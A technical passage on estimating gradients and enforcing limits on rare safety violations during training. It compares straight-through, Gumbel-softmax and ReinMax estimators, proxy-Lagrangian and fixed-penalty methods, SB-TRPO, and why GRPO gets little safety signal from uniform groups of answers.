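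Suppose there are only two actions, and the policy takes the unsafe one with probability $q=\sigma(\theta)$. Code the safe action as 0 and the unsafe one as 1. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, so with a logistic variable $L$, the sampled action $D$ and its blended version $y$ are

$$D=\mathbf{1}\{\theta+L>0\},\qquad y=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta+L}{\tau}\right).$$

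With two actions, the blend is therefore the sigmoid surrogate again, with the temperature as its width.

The loss must now accept values between 0 and 1, which no real action takes. Suppose a learned cost $f$ gives 0 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe one, and happens to follow $f(x)=x^3$ in between. The exact gradient is $q(1-q)\,[f(1)-f(0)]$, or 0.09 at $q=0.1$. Four approximations handle the discrete choice differently:

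- Gumbel-softmax computes the loss and the gradient from the blend, which gives $f'(y)\,y(1-y)/\tau$.
- The straight-through estimator computes the loss from the sampled action, but uses the derivative of $q$ where the derivative of $D$ should be. Its estimate is $f'(D)\,q(1-q)$.
- Straight-through Gumbel-softmax also computes the loss from the sampled action, but takes the missing derivative from the blend, which gives $f'(D)\,y(1-y)/\tau$.
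- ReinMax is a refinement of straight-through that Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, analyse. With two actions, its average is $q(1-q)$ times the mean of the slopes at 0 and 1.

| Estimator | Average gradient | Relative to the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum, or score-function average | 0.090 | 100% |
| Straight-through | 0.027 | 30% |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau=1$ | 0.042 | 47% |
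| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau=0.1$ | 0.080 | 89% |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, $\tau=1$ | 0.057 | 63% |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, $\tau=0.1$ | 0.121 | 134% |
| ReinMax | 0.135 | 150% |

Lowering the temperature removes the bias of plain Gumbel-softmax but adds variance, just as narrowing a surrogate does. The straight-through version stays biased, and its gradient tends to 150% of the exact gradient in this example. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, proves more generally that this bias need not vanish as the temperature goes to zero.

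The straight-through error gets worse as violations become rare. Nearly every sample is then the safe action, where the cubic is flat, so the estimate averages only $3q$ times the exact gradient, or 0.3% of it at $q=0.001$.

The estimated gradient can also point in the wrong direction. The curve $2x^2-x$ gives the same costs as $x^3$ for the two real actions, but it slopes downward at 0. The straight-through average becomes −60% of the exact gradient, so training would make the unsafe action more likely. The data can't rule out such a curve because they contain only real actions. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) notes that the bias is especially troublesome when the loss exists only for discrete outputs. A judge's verdict on text is such a loss, since a weighted average of two words is not text.

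In *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, He and Wu (2026) prove that no formula of this kind can be exact for every loss when the variable is one of the common discrete types. They then build estimators that are exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree. Straight-through is exact for linear losses, and ReinMax is exact for quadratic ones, including $2x^2-x$. More accurate estimators usually have higher variance. In a test by Wang and Bui on a model that compresses images into discrete codes, the standard deviation of the gradient was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. For a Poisson count, the variance of He and Wu's degree-4 estimator grows without limit as the average count approaches zero, so it is a poor choice for counting rare violations.

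*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues that biased gradients are acceptable because training needs only a useful direction of descent. Results from Jang and colleagues support this when the loss is smooth and every choice is common. They trained networks to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With ten-way choices inside the network, the test loss was 73.1 for the score-function estimator, 61.8 for straight-through and 59.0 for Gumbel-softmax. These results don't assure that biased gradients will work for a safety cost fitted only to real actions, so it is worth comparing the approximate gradient with the exact sum at a few states.

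### Mixing the two estimators

A differentiable simulator offers both a pathwise gradient $G_1$ and a score-function gradient $G_0$. Suh and colleagues combine them as

$$G_\alpha=\alpha\,G_1+(1-\alpha)\,G_0,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

If the two estimates are independent with variances $v_1$ and $v_0$, the mixture's variance is lowest at $\alpha=v_0/(v_0+v_1)$. This rule, called inverse-variance weighting, fails near a jump because empirical bias there gives the pathwise gradient nearly all the weight.

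Their remedy limits how much the disagreement between the two gradient estimates can add to the error. Let $B$ be the distance between $G_1$ and $G_0$, $r$ a confidence radius for the error in $G_0$, and $\gamma$ the error the designer will tolerate. The error of the mixture is at most $r+\alpha B$, so they require $r+\alpha B\le\gamma$. With $v_0=9$ and $v_1=1$, the variances alone would give $\alpha=0.9$. If $B=4$, $r=1$ and $\gamma=3$, the limit lowers $\alpha$ to 0.5. When $r$ exceeds $\gamma$, the method uses only the score-function gradient.

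In one test, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much momentum as possible. The pathwise gradient moved the aim so far that the ball missed the bar, and training never recovered. The mixture kept the aim a safe distance from the point where the ball would miss. In a task of pushing one block with another, the pathwise gradient did better than the score-function gradient when the contact springs were soft, but worse when they were 100 times stiffer. In a tennis task with 21 parameters and 200 time steps, the policy trained with the pathwise gradient kept missing balls. The policy trained with the mixture learned to return them, and it learned slightly faster than one trained with the score-function gradient alone.

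Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran these experiments and found the cap hard to use. The required tolerance $\gamma$ ranged from 0.005 to $10^8$ across tasks. With only 10 samples, the confidence radius was so wide that the method discarded the pathwise gradient even where it was accurate.

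Their replacement, DDCG (discontinuity detection composite gradient), checks whether the pathwise gradients vary as much as the losses imply they should. Let $\hat v$ be the measured variance of the single-draw pathwise gradients, $e$ an allowance for sampling error and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the injected noise. DDCG uses inverse-variance weighting if

$$\hat v+e\;\ge\;2(1-c)\,\frac{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}[f]}{\sigma^2}-2\,\lVert G_1\rVert^2,$$

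and otherwise uses the score-function gradient alone. The constant $c$ sets how far the loss may depart from a quadratic. A straight line passes, because its constant slope fully explains why the losses vary. A step fails, because the losses vary while every gradient is zero. In the running example at $\theta=0$, with $c=0.3$, the right side is 0.35 and the left side is only the allowance.

DDCG worked with $c=0.3$ on every task, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 gave nearly the same results. In the friction and tennis tasks, inverse-variance weighting alone stalled, while DDCG and the capped mixture kept improving. But the test can detect a jump only if some of the samples cross it. At a violation rate of 0.001, 37% of batches of 1,000 contain no violation. All the losses in such a batch are equal, so the test treats the step as smooth.

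Onoda and colleagues also asked whether jumps are the main obstacle in ordinary robot training. They developed IVW-H, which computes a separate inverse-variance weight for each time step and control from the spread across parallel simulations, without detecting jumps. They tested it on balancing a pole, on a one-legged hopper with contacts 50 times stiffer than usual, and on a four-legged robot with contacts 10 times stiffer. IVW-H earned the highest reward on the four-legged robot and beat ordinary inverse-variance weighting on the hopper. On the pole, every method did about equally well except the score-function gradient, which did worse. The capped mixture did not beat ordinary inverse-variance weighting on the robots, even after tuning.

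They conclude that controlling variance often matters more than detecting discontinuities. The evidence for this is indirect, because they did not run DDCG on the three robots. Stiff contacts are also continuous, unlike a violation indicator, so the finding applies best to training on a smooth surrogate of the margin. When the loss is the raw indicator, the weight on the pathwise gradient should be zero.

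### Programs with branches

Sometimes the jump comes from ordinary code around the network, as in an example from Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*. A network maps an input $x$ between −5 and 5 to $y$. If $y\le1$, the program sets $z=x+10$, and otherwise $z=x-5$. The rule is that $z$ must not exceed 1, so the program breaks it exactly when $y\le1$. But the network affects $z$ only through the choice of branch, so a pathwise gradient is zero.

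Their method, Differentiable Symbolic Execution, runs the program on ranges instead of single values. Suppose the network's outputs lie between −2 and 2. Outputs from −2 to 1 lead to the first branch, so the method gives that branch a probability of $3/4$. Raising the top of the range from 2 to 2.1 lowers this probability to $3/4.1$, or about 0.73, so the probability has a slope that training can use.

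Each path $\rho$ through the program also gets a loss $U_\theta(\rho)$, which approximates the worst violation within its ranges. The gradient of the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla U_\theta(\rho)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[U_\theta(\rho)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\rho)\big].$$

The first term makes each path safer, as a pathwise gradient would. The second is a score-function term that makes the program less likely to take unsafe paths. In the example, only the second term is non-zero.

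Each branch probability measures the share of the output range that falls in that branch, not how often inputs lead there. A network that outputs 0 for nearly every input could still have outputs ranging from −2 to 2, and the method would assign the same $3/4$. The method is therefore better suited to requiring that no input ever break the rule than to limiting the violation rate. An average loss of exactly zero over all paths proves the program safe, but an average over sampled paths can miss an unsafe path that has a tiny probability.

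Yang and Chaudhuri compared their method with an extended version of DIFFAI, which also trains on worst-case ranges but can't learn to switch branches. They divided the inputs finely and measured the share of paths that a verifier could prove safe. In two kinds of test program where the network only chose the branch, this share was 70% to 100% for their method and zero for DIFFAI. On thermostat, aircraft, racetrack and pole-balancing tasks, their method reached about 80% with 200 training examples. DIFFAI needed 10,000 to match that on the thermostat and failed to produce safe programs for the other three. Training took from under an hour for the thermostat to about 13 hours for the racetrack.

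Dividing the inputs more finely makes the ranges more accurate, but it can also remove the gradient that would move the program towards another branch. This happens once each piece follows a single path, because every branch probability is then 0 or 1.

### Choosing an estimator

| Situation | Gradient to use | Bias | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few actions with known safety labels | Exact sum over the unsafe actions | None | A rule for the most likely action doesn't protect a policy that samples |
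| Yes-or-no verdicts on text, or a simulator without derivatives | Score-function estimator with a baseline | None if the range of outcomes is fixed | Noise |
| Known noise and a continuous loss | Pathwise estimator | None | High variance from steep losses or chaotic motion |
| Differentiable simulator with stiff but continuous contacts | Inverse-variance weighting at each step (IVW-H) | Small on average, but possibly large in small batches | Contacts so stiff that few samples show their slope |
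| Differentiable simulator with real jumps | Mixture with a detector (DDCG) | Small where the detector works | Jumps that no sample crosses |
| Discrete choices that feed a differentiable loss | Gumbel-softmax, or ReinMax if the loss needs real actions | Depends on the loss between actions | A gradient with the wrong sign |
| Code with branches and known input ranges | Differentiable Symbolic Execution | Targets worst cases, not the violation rate | Unsafe paths that sampling misses |

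## Enforcing the limit during training

A program that can estimate the gradient of the safety term must still set that gradient's weight relative to the task. In the running example, suppose every unit the robot moves towards the forbidden zone saves time worth 1. The task loss is then $L(\theta)=-\theta$, which pushes the robot forward at every aiming point. To hold the violation rate at 0.001, the safety term has to balance that push at $\theta=-3.09$.

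### Four update rules

The simplest method adds the surrogate to the loss with a fixed weight $\lambda$. With $\bar s$ for the average surrogate over a batch and $\eta$ for the learning rate, each step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(\nabla L+\lambda\nabla\bar s\big).$$

This rule does not include the limit $\varepsilon$, so the designer has to find the $\lambda$ that gives a violation rate of $\varepsilon$. With an exact safety gradient, the robot stops where $\lambda\varphi(\theta)=1$, and $\lambda=297$ gives a violation rate of 0.001. A weight of 100 gives 0.0033, and 1,000 gives 0.0003. If time later becomes twice as valuable, the rate at $\lambda=297$ rises to 0.0021.

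The multiplier method uses the same step for the parameters but also adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(\bar s-\varepsilon)\big).$$

The weight rises while the average surrogate is above the limit and falls while there is slack, so nobody has to guess it.

General-purpose solvers impose the limit directly. A common type replaces it with a straight-line approximation at each iteration and looks for the best step $\Delta$:

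$$\min_\Delta\;\nabla L\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar s+\nabla\bar s\cdot\Delta\le\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ approximates the curvature. This suits problems with a fixed set of scenarios and few variables, such as the farm and the gas flare in Cao and Zavala's tests. It suits neural networks badly, because $H$ has a row for every parameter and each iteration needs the surrogate's average over the whole dataset.

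Reinforcement learning often uses a trust region, which caps how much one update may change the policy, since estimates from the current policy's runs are reliable only for similar policies. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm from 2017, solves

$$\max_\Delta\;\nabla R\cdot\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad C+\nabla C\cdot\Delta\le d,\quad \tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta\le\delta.$$

Here $R$ is the expected reward, $C$ is the expected total cost of a run, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. The matrix $F$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. If no permitted step meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as possible.

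### The proxy-Lagrangian

Updating the multiplier from the surrogate enforces the limit on the surrogate instead of on actual violations. This is why a sigmoid of width 0.5 puts the robot at −4.44 instead of −3.09. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) avoids this problem by using the surrogate to update the parameters and the true count of violations to update the multiplier. This works because the multiplier update needs only the constraint's value, while the parameter update needs its gradient.

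With one limit, their method, the proxy-Lagrangian, gives the task a weight $\lambda_0$ and the safety term a weight $\lambda_1$. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_0$ plays the part of $\lambda$. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch, and compute both the average surrogate $\bar s$ and the true share of violations $\hat p$.
2. Move the parameters against $\lambda_0\nabla L+\lambda_1\nabla\bar s$.
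3. Shift weight towards safety if $\hat p>\varepsilon$, and towards the task if $\hat p<\varepsilon$.
4. Save a copy of the model at regular intervals.

The wide sigmoid's gradient at −3.09 is about six times too large, so the multiplier settles near 48 instead of 297, and the robot still stops at −3.09. But a multiplier can only scale the surrogate's gradient and cannot change its direction. If training with a wide surrogate makes a car brake later, a larger multiplier makes the car learn this behavior faster.

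Cotter and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data, where a linear model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. In each of four groups, the model had to recognise high earners at no less than 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the test error was 14.2% and the rate for Black people was 81.6% of the overall rate. Using a hinge surrogate for both updates raised this ratio to 111% and the error to 15.5%. The proxy-Lagrangian brought the error back to 14.2% with a ratio of 94.9%, slightly below the target, although the model had met it on the training data. The hinge version's larger margin had left room for this kind of sampling error.

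In their longer paper on non-differentiable constraints, Cotter and colleagues predicted which customers would sign up for a bank product. The share of positive predictions in any of five age groups could exceed the overall share by at most two percentage points. With the hinge for both updates, the final model predicted the more common answer for everyone and had a test error of 11.4%. The proxy-Lagrangian's final model met the limit with an error of 9.5%, compared with 9.4% for the unconstrained model, which broke it. In another run on Adult, however, the recommended mixture of models exceeded the allowed gap by 0.056 on the test data, as much as the unconstrained model did.

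An ordinary multiplier method minimises a function over the parameters and maximises the same function over the multiplier, which makes training a zero-sum game. With two different functions, the game is no longer zero-sum, and finding a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, is computationally hard in general. Cotter and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker equilibrium, in which no fixed rule for moving weight between the terms would, in hindsight, have done much better than the weights actually used. To reach it, step 3 keeps a small matrix, multiplies its entries by exponentials of the measured excess, and takes the weights from the matrix's stationary distribution.

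They prove that the result nearly meets the true limit on average, and that its task loss is nearly as low as that of the best model meeting the *surrogate's* limit. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee better task performance than the surrogate alone would give, and the improvement on Adult is an experimental finding. The proof also requires either convex losses and surrogates or a perfect optimiser, so it doesn't cover ordinary neural-network training.

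"On average" here means over a random choice of saved models. In some problems, training has no single model and multiplier to settle on. In one example, the best parameters for any multiplier lie at a corner of the permitted region, and every corner breaks a constraint. A mixture of corners can still satisfy the constraints on average. Cotter and colleagues choose the mixture with a linear program. The mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints, so a single safety limit needs at most two.

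Such a mixture may be unacceptable for safety. Suppose one model never breaks the rule and the other breaks it once in a hundred requests. Sending 10% of requests to the second model gives an overall violation rate of 0.001, which meets a limit of 0.001, but those requests are handled by a model whose own rate is ten times the limit. The alternative is to use the best single saved model, which has no guarantee. On the bank data, that model did well, with an error of 9.3% and no violation of the limit on the test set.

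*Linear classification with rate constraints*, a tutorial for Cooper, an open-source library that adds constraints to PyTorch training, shows how to implement the method. For each constraint, the programmer supplies `violation`, which the library differentiates to update the parameters, and `strict_violation`, which it uses to update the multiplier. In the example, a linear classifier must label at least 70% of 400 points blue. It labels 50% blue without the constraint, 66% when the surrogate is used for both updates, and 70% when the surrogate is used only to update the parameters. The surrogate is the average predicted probability of blue, which here makes the constraint too loose rather than too strict.

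The tutorial takes plain gradient steps on the multiplier and keeps the last model, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply. Cotter and colleagues also tried a simpler multiplier step of this kind on the bank data, and the final model met the limit with an error of 10.1%. All these tests constrain common events, which are frequent enough to count reasonably well in a batch.

### A multiplier when violations are rare

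With rare violations, the true count is unbiased but very noisy. Take batches of 100 runs, a limit of 0.001 and a multiplier step size $\eta_\lambda$ of 5,000. A clean batch has $\hat p=0$, so it lowers $\lambda$ by $5{,}000\times0.001=5$. A batch with one violation has $\hat p=0.01$ and raises $\lambda$ by $5{,}000\times0.009=45$. If the robot follows the exact safety gradient and adjusts fully to each new $\lambda$, one possible sequence is:

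| Moment | $\lambda$ | Aiming point | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In balance | 297 | −3.09 | 0.0010 |
| After 10 clean batches | 247 | −3.03 | 0.0012 |
| After 30 clean batches | 147 | −2.85 | 0.0022 |
| After one violation in the next batch | 192 | −2.95 | 0.0016 |

At a violation rate of 0.001, 90% of batches contain no violations, and the chance that the next 30 are all clean is about 5%. The robot therefore creeps towards the zone during lucky runs of clean batches, and a single violation undoes only part of the drift. After about 60 clean batches, $\lambda$ would reach zero. When $\lambda$ is below about 2.5, the safety term is too weak to stop the robot anywhere, so setting a minimum value for $\lambda$ is a sensible precaution.

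A smaller step size makes the multiplier $\lambda$ less noisy but slower to respond. In a linear approximation, $\lambda$ typically scatters by 83 around its balance point and takes about 54 batches to respond. Cutting the step size to 500 reduces the scatter to 26 but lengthens the response time to about 545 batches, which delays the correction if the policy becomes dangerous.

Averaging the count over a window has limited benefit. Over the last 100 batches, or 10,000 runs, the expected number of violations is ten, so the typical error is still 32%. Each violation raises $\lambda$ by the same total amount as before, but by 0.5 per batch for 100 batches instead of by 50 at once. The window also delays the signal by about 50 batches on average. At the larger step size, that is nearly as long as the response time, so $\lambda$ overshoots and oscillates. Many of the counted runs also come from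 older policies. A window therefore works best with a smaller step size.

A tighter internal limit protects against the remaining scatter. If training targets 0.0005, the robot aims at −3.29 and gives up 0.2 units of distance. In the same approximation, scatter in the multiplier moves the true rate by only about 0.0001, which leaves it well below 0.001. The tighter limit also allows for the sampling error that pushed the Adult model just below its target. But at this limit violations appear only about once in 20 batches, so each batch provides even less information about the true rate.

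### A fixed penalty for a language model

Pandit and colleagues drop the adaptive multiplier in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They object that its guarantee holds only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large language model isn't practical. They maximise

$$R(\theta)-\lambda\max\big(C(\theta)-d,\,0\big)$$

instead, where $R$ is the average helpfulness reward, $C$ the average harm score and $\lambda$ is fixed. The penalty disappears once the average harm score is within the limit $d$, so training has no reason to make the model safer than that.

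By their theorem, if rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/e$, the best possible solution of this problem exceeds the limit by at most $e$, and its reward is at least that of the best policy within the limit. The first part holds because an excess larger than $e$ would put the objective below $R_{\max}-\lambda e\le0$, whereas a policy within the limit incurs no penalty and scores at least 0. This assumes that such a policy's average reward isn't negative, which the theorem doesn't state. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the same argument requires $\lambda\ge 2R_{\max}/e$.

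With rewards up to 10 and a tolerated excess of 0.001, the required weight is 10,000. Pandit and colleagues train with $\lambda=20$. At that weight, the theorem allows the harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, to exceed the limit by up to 0.5. Training may also fail to find the best solution, so "certifiable" in the paper's title describes the objective better than the trained model.

In practice, the program applies the safety gradient only when a batch's average harm score is above $d$. Suppose $d=0.4$, and one answer in a thousand scores 1 while the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.051, so the penalty stays off and the harmful answer has no effect on training. A penalty on the violation count can instead switch on when the model is within the limit. With a limit of 0.001 and batches of 100, a single violation switches it on, and even at half the permitted rate, 4.9% of batches contain at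 least one. Cotter and colleagues had already objected to penalties of this form because checking whether the limit is broken requires the whole dataset, not a small batch.

The method nevertheless did well in tests. An appendix also separates the effect of the penalty from that of the classifier, despite the paper's listing this as future work. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, human judges rated these shares of answers safe:

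| Harm score used in training | Adaptive multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues' classifier | 71.0% | 91.5% |

The penalty alone adds 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model, about twice the standard error for 200 prompts, and 20.5 points with the classifier. The share of answers rated both safe and helpful follows the same pattern, rising from 47.0% to 85.5%. The classifier also helps when the enforcement method stays the same, which strengthens the case for classifier scores. But 8.5% of the best model's answers were still unsafe, so these results are not evidence about violations as rare as one in a thousand.

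Their direct comparison of adaptive and fixed weights is harder to interpret. With an adaptive weight between 3 and 10, their classifier still scored many answers to jailbreak prompts as unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, it scored every answer as safe, but helpfulness fell sharply. The fixed weight was at least three times as large, which may explain the difference better than the fact that it was fixed.

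### Hard limits and sparse costs

Some designers want no violations at all, so they set the limit to zero. A multiplier then stops working as intended, because the measured excess is never negative. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) points out that the multiplier can only rise, which makes the outcome depend heavily on its starting value.

CPO has a different weakness when the limit is zero. Wagner and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that can earn a reward by entering a second state, where one action is safe and the other is not. The fastest way to reduce violations includes entering that state less often. CPO's updates never raise the probability of entering it again, even after the robot has learned the safe action there.

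Their algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), demands only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. It computes the best step for the reward, $\Delta_r$, and the best step for the cost, $\Delta_c$, and mixes them:

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\Delta_r+\mu\Delta_c,\qquad \mu=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{a-\beta b}{a-b}\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the changes in cost that the gradient predicts for $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_c$. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With $\beta=0.75$, the update must lower the cost by 1.5, so $\mu=2.5/3=0.83$. If the reward step already lowers the cost by 1.6, $\mu$ is zero and the update uses the reward step alone.

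For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues proved that an idealised version with $\beta<1$ reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. They then trained simulated robots for 20 million steps with $\beta=0.75$, setting a cost limit of zero for every competing method. The table shows the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero, and the share of episodes without a violation. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are standard multiplier methods.

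| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5, 99% | 7.5, 86% | 11, 81% | 0.96, 99% |
| Car Push | 0.38, 71% | −0.13, 65% | −0.19, 89% | −1.3, 93% |
| Point Goal | 1.6, 68% | 1.3, 47% | 0.09, 79% | −1.3, 86% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48, 98% | 18, 57% | 1.3, 33% | −3.8, 99% |

SB-TRPO offers the best compromise on most of these tasks, but it doesn't enforce a hard limit. On Point Goal, 32% of its episodes contain a violation. The share is lower for CPO, but CPO accomplishes nothing useful. Updating the multiplier more carefully didn't solve the problem either. RCPO, which updates its multiplier slowly, had an average cost of 12 on Point Goal and a reward of about zero. A version with extra terms to damp oscillations had a cost of 17 and a reward of −2.3, compared with 18 and 2.4 for SB-TRPO.

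Relaxing the cost limit to 15 did not help the competing methods either: they became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs and noisy gradients, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment. Sparse costs also affect SB-TRPO's rule. If a batch contains no violation and the estimated cost gradient is zero, $\mu$ is zero and the whole update goes toward increasing reward. At a violation rate of 0.001, 98% of batches of 20 episodes would contain no violation.

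### Fixed or adaptive weights

A fixed weight is easier to reproduce and doesn't loosen after several batches that happen to contain no violations. With a single limit, it is practical to find the weight by training several models with different weights, measuring their violation rates on large fresh samples, and keeping the best model that meets the limit. Cotter and colleagues report that an earlier fairness study used such a search and found single models generally as good as randomised mixtures on test data. But the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of limits. Testing every combination of ten candidate weights for each of three limits requires 1,000 runs.

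An adaptive weight avoids that search. If it is updated using counts of actual violations, it also corrects the size of the surrogate's gradient as the policy changes. But this requires enough violations to count. At a limit of 5%, a batch of 100 runs contains about five violations, which is enough to usefully update the weight at every step. At a limit of 0.1%, it is usually better to adapt the weight early, while violations are still common, and then change it only after counting violations over tens of thousands of runs.

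## How rarity weakens the gradient

When most batches contain no violations, there is little signal for updating the multiplier or estimating the safety gradient. Rarity causes three distinct problems that are easy to confuse: the true gradient of the violation rate is small, the estimate of it is noisy, and many batches contain no violation. The table shows each problem in the running example at a violation rate of 0.001, using the score-function estimator and batches of 256 runs.

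| Problem | Size in the example | Does a larger safety weight help? | Does a larger batch help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small true gradient | 0.0034, against 0.40 at a violation rate of one half | Yes | No |
| Noisy estimate | Typical error about twice the true gradient | No | Yes |
| No violation in the batch | 77% of batches | No | Yes |

### Batches and groups without a violation

If each outcome independently breaks the rule with probability $p$, a batch of $N$ outcomes contains no violation with probability $(1-p)^N$:

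| Violation rate | 16 outcomes | 256 outcomes | 1,000 outcomes | 3,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 77% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

The score-function estimator weights each run by its verdict, so a batch with no violations gives a gradient of zero. A batch of 256 with one violation gives an estimate of about 0.013, four times the true derivative. Even if a baseline of 0.001 is subtracted from each verdict, the estimate from a batch with no violations is on average only a thousandth of the true derivative.

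Language models often train on much smaller sets of answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, the model writes $G$ answers to each prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

This number, the advantage, multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that without the division GRPO is the score-function estimator with the group's average reward as its baseline. Suppose a safe answer earns 1 and a violation earns 0. In a group of 16 with one violation, the average is 0.9375, so before the division the violation gets −0.9375 and each safe answer gets 0.0625. If all 16 answers are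 safe, every reward equals the average, so the prompt contributes no safety gradient.

A group gives a signal only if it contains both safe and unsafe answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, write the probability of this as

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G,$$

which is 1.6% for 16 answers at a violation rate of 0.001, or one group in 63. The grouping itself adds almost no bias. Without the division, the average gradient over all groups is 15/16 of the true one, but nearly all groups contribute nothing to it.

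The violation rate of each prompt matters more than the average over prompts. An average of 0.001 can arise in several ways:

- Every prompt has a rate of 0.001, and 1.6% of groups are mixed.
- One prompt in 100 has a rate of 10% and the rest have none. On that prompt 81% of groups are mixed, or 0.8% of all groups.
- One prompt in 1,000 always produces a violation. No group is ever mixed, and GRPO gets no safety gradient from any prompt.

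The model most needs correcting when every answer in a group is unsafe, but such a group has the same zero advantages as one in which every answer is safe. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful prompts, half the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe.

Uniform groups are common well before violations become rare. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups are uniform, which is about 4.2% for groups of 16 answers. At the worst point of training in that study, 85% of groups produced no gradient.

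A uniform group can still change the model through other terms in the loss. As a lemma in *ExTra* (2026) states, the reward part of the gradient vanishes but any penalty for moving away from a reference model remains. Some programs also add a bonus for entropy, meaning variety in the answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the answers within reach are unsafe, the penalty and the bonus together push the model towards probabilities proportional to

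$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights on the penalty and the bonus. With equal weights, two harmful answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% move towards 67% and 33%. The harmful answers become more varied but no less harmful.

The same formula suggests a risk for prompts that are almost always safe. If a prompt has one safe answer with probability 99.9% and one harmful answer with probability 0.1%, equal weights pull the harmful answer's probability towards 3.1%. Nothing opposes this pull until a harmful answer appears in a group.

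### Discarding uniform groups or learning from them

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *No Prompt Left Behind* that uniform groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch when they trained models on mathematics. Generating answers took about half of each training step, so much of that time was wasted. One common response is to discard uniform groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. In their experiments, this took three to five times as many answers for the same number of updates. At a violation rate of 0.001, finding each mixed group would take about 63 groups, or 1,000 answers.

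Le and colleagues instead make answers more likely when the whole group is correct and less likely when the whole group is wrong, with larger changes for some tokens than others. This raised accuracy by up to 8.6 percentage points over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks.

Rewarding every safe outcome equally is less promising when violations are rare. It gives the right gradient on average, because making safe outcomes more likely must make violations less likely. But in the running example, the estimate from safe runs alone has about 87 times the variance of the estimate from violations. Nearly all of that variance is noise from ordinary runs that happened to stop a little nearer or further away.

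When every answer to a prompt is unsafe, Chen, Zhang and colleagues add a supervised loss on a safe reference answer. This loss doesn't depend on differences between answers in the group. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave harmful answers 38.2% of the time before training, 32.6% after GRPO and 3.2% after their full method. The full method also changes the rewards and selects which answers to train on, so the supervised loss may not account for the whole improvement.

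### Deriving the relative variance

Let $I$ be the verdict on a run, with 1 for a violation, and let $s$ be the gradient of the run's log-probability. Each run contributes $Is$ to the score-function estimate, which is non-zero only for violations. Write $m$ for the average of $s$ over violations and $S$ for the average of $\lVert s\rVert^2$ over violations. The true gradient is then $pm$, the mean squared contribution is $pS$, and for $N$ independent runs

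$$\text{relative variance}=\frac{pS-p^2\lVert m\rVert^2}{N\,p^2\lVert m\rVert^2}=\frac{R}{pN}-\frac1N,\qquad R=\frac{S}{\lVert m\rVert^2}.$$

A mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so $R\ge1$. The relative variance is therefore at least $(1-p)/(pN)$, which is the relative variance of counting violations. Tangri and Calliess point out that this lower bound holds for every policy.

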